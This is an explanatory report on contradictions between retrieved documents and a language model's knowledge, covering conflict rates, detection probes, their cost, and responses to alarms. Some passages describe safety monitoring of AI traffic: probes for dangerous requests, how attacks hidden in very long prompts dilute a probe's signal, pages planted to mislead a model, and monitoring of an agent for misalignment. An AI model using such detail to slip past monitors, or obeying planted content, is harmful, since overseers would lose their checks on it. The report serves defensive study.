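*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) examined the snippets that three commercial search services returned for 100 questions. Contradictions made up 63 of 1,723 snippets from Brave (3.7%), 54 of 2,059 from Tavily (2.6%) and 65 of 1,852 from Firecrawl (3.5%). These rates are low, but each service returned about 17 to 21 snippets per question, which works out to more than one contradicting snippet for every two questions.

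*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the summary written by a language model with the web page extract that Google can show on the same results page. The two were inconsistent for 32.3% of the 322 baby care and pregnancy queries that produced both. Contradictions among retrieved texts also seem common. Pham Van and Tran cite a 2026 finding that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs, more than twice the 25% that Liu and colleagues found for unambiguous questions.

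Test collections contain far more conflicts than most of these figures suggest, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. In the three collections used by *ConflictRAG*, 100%, 75% and about 68% of questions had a detected conflict. If 75% of cases contain a conflict, a detector that catches 90% of conflicts and flags 10% of cases without one will be right in 96% of its alarms. That share falls to 68% if 19.2% of cases contain a conflict, and to 22% if only 3% do.

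### From synthetic passages to real documents

Many laboratory experiments start with a correct answer and contradict it with invented text. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead started with wrong answers and contradicted them with real documents. They asked models questions from six standard collections without any document and discarded the correct answers. They also discarded wrong answers that the document didn't contradict, such as ones that were too broad. Then they asked the remaining questions again with the real document, which always contained the right answer.

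The share of questions that produced such a conflict varied widely. For Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, it was 14% on one trivia collection and 78% on questions about news articles. An operator therefore can't assume that the conflict rate for one subject holds for another.

Across three open models, only 0.1% to 6.2% of replies repeated the wrong closed-book answer, depending on the model and collection. Longpre and colleagues had found rates of up to 20% on general-knowledge questions and 75% on news with their name-swapped passages. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. But Mixtral gave a different wrong answer to about 21% of these questions, so a model can follow the document and still misread it. The experiment also assumed perfect retrieval, with one relevant and accurate document per question.

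The remaining failures include conflicts that a simple detector would miss. One document said that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest. The model had answered "Beyoncé" without the document and gave the same answer with it. A detector that only searched the document for the closed-book answer would find "Beyoncé" and miss the conflict. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 5% to 28% of the conflicting documents, depending on the collection. Models were 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared in the document. When the researchers added the wrong answer after the words "Unrelated text", the share of general-knowledge questions on which Llama2-7B kept it rose from 1.4% to 12.5%.

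Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also tested imperfect retrieval. They took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and collected up to five pieces of evidence for each, mostly paragraphs from Google and Bing results. Human annotators judged whether each of the 5,490 pieces supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide. Half of the pieces had no clear stance or were insufficient.

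Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict conflicted with 58% of the supporting evidence. In two synthetic collections, the comparable rates were 97% for supporting evidence and 71% for refuting evidence. The 58% rate contradicts the paper's description of conflicts as rare in retrieved data. It also can't serve as an estimate for ordinary use, because fact-checkers choose claims that people already doubt.

Hagström and colleagues also measured how much the evidence changed each model's verdict, as a share of the largest change possible. If evidence refutes a claim and raises the probability of "False" from 0.2 to 0.6, it has produced half of the possible rise:

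(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

Refuting evidence often moved the models in the wrong direction on the synthetic collections, but retrieved evidence seldom did. No single property of a text, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted its effect well. Rules about model behaviour drawn from synthetic passages may therefore fail on real ones.

Inconclusive text poses a particular risk of false alarms. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a language model that judges whether a new document contradicts an existing one. On FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence, the model wrongly flagged a contradiction in 11.3% of pairs where the evidence supported the claim and 30.7% of pairs where the evidence was insufficient. Tests that use only clear support and clear contradiction leave out insufficient evidence, which made up half of the evidence that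 Hagström and colleagues retrieved.

### Access and cost

Only the organisation running a model can read its hidden states, which is usually the developer for a closed model and whoever hosts it for an open one. A business that uses another company's model through a text interface has to compare outputs or persuade the developer to supply a probe.

Even with access, a probe is harder to run in a live service than in a laboratory. Serving software processes many users' requests together, and the mix changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that matches each vector to its request and token. The library must also give the probe the same kind of vector it was trained on. With Llama models, a common serving program keeps the latest feed-forward output separate from the rest of the hidden state. A careless connection would give the probe only the feed-forward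 output, without an error message.

An operator can run a probe before each new token, where the probe can stop the answer, or alongside generation, where it only reports. Khatri measured the first arrangement with GPT-2 on a laptop processor. Eight small neural probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time per token. The share would be larger on a graphics processor, where tokens take much less time, but Khatri has not measured it. In another test, a deliberately slow probe ran alongside generation, and the system had to either discard about half the readings or generate text at about half the speed.

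Probes need very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, by their rule of thumb of two operations per parameter.

In RAG, this advantage over a second run can be small. If the documents take up 5,000 tokens and the question and answer together take up 100, a second run without the documents processes only those 100 tokens and adds about 2% to the computation. It adds much more computation when the model reasons at length before answering, because the second run also has to generate a long text.

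Checking documents as they enter a collection avoids most of the computation per answer and needs no hidden states. The judge in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found 85.3% of contradictions when they stood alone and 84.3% when five consistent claims surrounded them, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 92.1% to 81.9%. This method compares documents with each other, so it can't detect when a whole collection contradicts the model.

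### Probes that already run on live traffic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published accounts of probes that check live traffic for dangerous requests. A search of developers' publications up to early December 2026 found no account of a live product that uses a probe to detect knowledge conflicts.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. In their best arrangement, a probe classified the clear cases and a language model classified the uncertain ones. Passing about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

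Anthropic uses a similar design against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, a trial that typically records decisions without enforcing them. A linear probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a larger classifier. Together they flagged 0.05% of queries. *Exstill* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that such screening adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its deployed Astra model for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computation.

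A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 alarms per million queries, few enough for people to review. If a detector of poisoned answers had a false positive rate that low and still caught 98 of the 100 poisoned answers in the opening example, about 16% of its alarms would be real.

A conflict alarm would have difficulty matching this. Requests for help with weapons are rare, whereas conflicts may affect a fifth of answers, and most conflicts are harmless or even useful. A conflict probe would therefore pass much more traffic to the second stage, which would have to work out which source is right, a harder task than confirming that a request is dangerous.

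### Thresholds, new models and long tasks

To set the alarm threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of several error rates:

total error = Σ (wᵢ × errorᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. The first weight is so high because almost all traffic is harmless. A conflict alarm's operator would have to choose different weights for different uses, since missing a conflict about a drug dose matters more than missing one about a film director.

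Developers would have to train a new probe for each new model, or at least retest the old one. Khatri warns that probes can get worse with new versions of a model, new prompt formats and new subjects. For a conflict probe, the correct labels also change with the model. A developer can reuse the label on a request for help with a cyberattack, because the request is dangerous whichever model receives it. But an article that conflicts with what one model learned may match what its successor learned, so the developer would have to collect closed-book answers again for each model.

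Long tasks create further errors. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. One probe that used only the highest scores had the opposite problem and flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. Training an older kind of probe on long prompts worked about as well, but increased training costs 22-fold.

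An AI agent may read hundreds of search results, files and program outputs during one task. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a task with 200 of them would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Many genuine conflicts would also be routine, because they arise when the model's training data is out of date. For example, a clock may give a later date than the model expects, or a manual may describe a newer version of a program. Stopping the agent at every alarm would make it unusable, so an operator might reserve alarms for results that lead to an important action.

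### What should happen after an alarm?

Some designers want the model to follow its documents. There are good reasons for this when an operator has chosen the documents carefully. Readers can check the answer against its source, and the operator can update the system without retraining the model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses its conflict probe in this way. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty when later tokens give little attention α to the tokens of a conflicting sentence:

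attention penalty = average of (1 − α)

On one set of questions, this system raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that exactly matched the expected one from 49.0% to 91.7%. However, that test puts false statements in the context and counts answers that match them as correct. Training that makes a model follow an accurate manual would also make it follow a page planted to mislead it.

Others want the answer most likely to be true. Pham Van and Tran argue that any rule fixed in advance, such as always following the document, must fail somewhere. If π is the share of documents that are right, the average score of a fixed rule is:

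S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents)

In one test, only the facts supplied with each question changed, and each method's score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. These methods would score close to zero if half of the contexts were wrong.

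Their own system lets the operator state π. It first estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, using data in which a quarter of the contexts were right. It then adjusts the estimate for any answer that comes from the context, where logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)]:

logit(new estimate) = logit(old estimate) + logit(π) − logit(0.25)

An answer's estimated chance of being right would rise from 40% to 67% if half of the operator's documents are right, and to 95% if 90% are. The system answers only if this estimate exceeds 50%, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 points on average, which is positive only when q is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead, the threshold would be 90%.

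The system beat the best alternative by 15.9 points with Qwen and 7.5 with Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own test. It did less well on unfamiliar material. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered answers, the Llama version assigned an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. A method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of questions scored higher there, but did 53.9 points worse than the system when the documents were unaltered. Abstaining therefore works well when most sources are bad but lowers the score when they are good. An operator also has to know roughly how reliable the documents are, which may be difficult on the open web.

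A third group favours telling the user about the disagreement. The system can do this without determining which side is right, and the user may have information that the system lacks. Models seldom do this unprompted. Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, placed three incompatible statements in long documents and found that models almost always chose one without signalling uncertainty. An alarm could trigger a warning to the user in such cases.

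If a fifth of answers carried a warning, users would probably learn to ignore it. A warning can also make a false claim look like a credible alternative. The warning's wording could depend on the type of conflict. The classification instructions in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* separate outdated information from misinformation. For an outdated answer, the system could give the current one with its date. If a page is clearly wrong, giving its claim equal weight would mislead the user.

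Fetching more evidence is often the best next step when the user wants the true answer, because it can resolve the conflict instead of just reporting it. It adds delay, and it helps only if the new sources are independent of the first. For an obscure subject, there may be no independent source.

The system should consider the user's request before making any of these choices, because the request determines which source the answer should come from. If someone asks what a contract says, the system should report the contract's wording even if it contradicts the model, perhaps with a note about the discrepancy. If someone asks for a safe drug dose, it should look for more evidence and, if that doesn't resolve the disagreement, explain it or abstain. Steering the model towards its documents by default makes sense mainly for collections that the operator controls and keeps up to date.

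### Instructions and claims in developers' rules

OpenAI's public rules for its models, the Model Spec, address the related problem of which instructions a model should follow when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "Chain of Command" for resolving these conflicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default.

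This ranking helps a model disregard planted instructions, but it doesn't help with planted claims. A model that ignores a document's instructions still has to decide whether to accept its claims.
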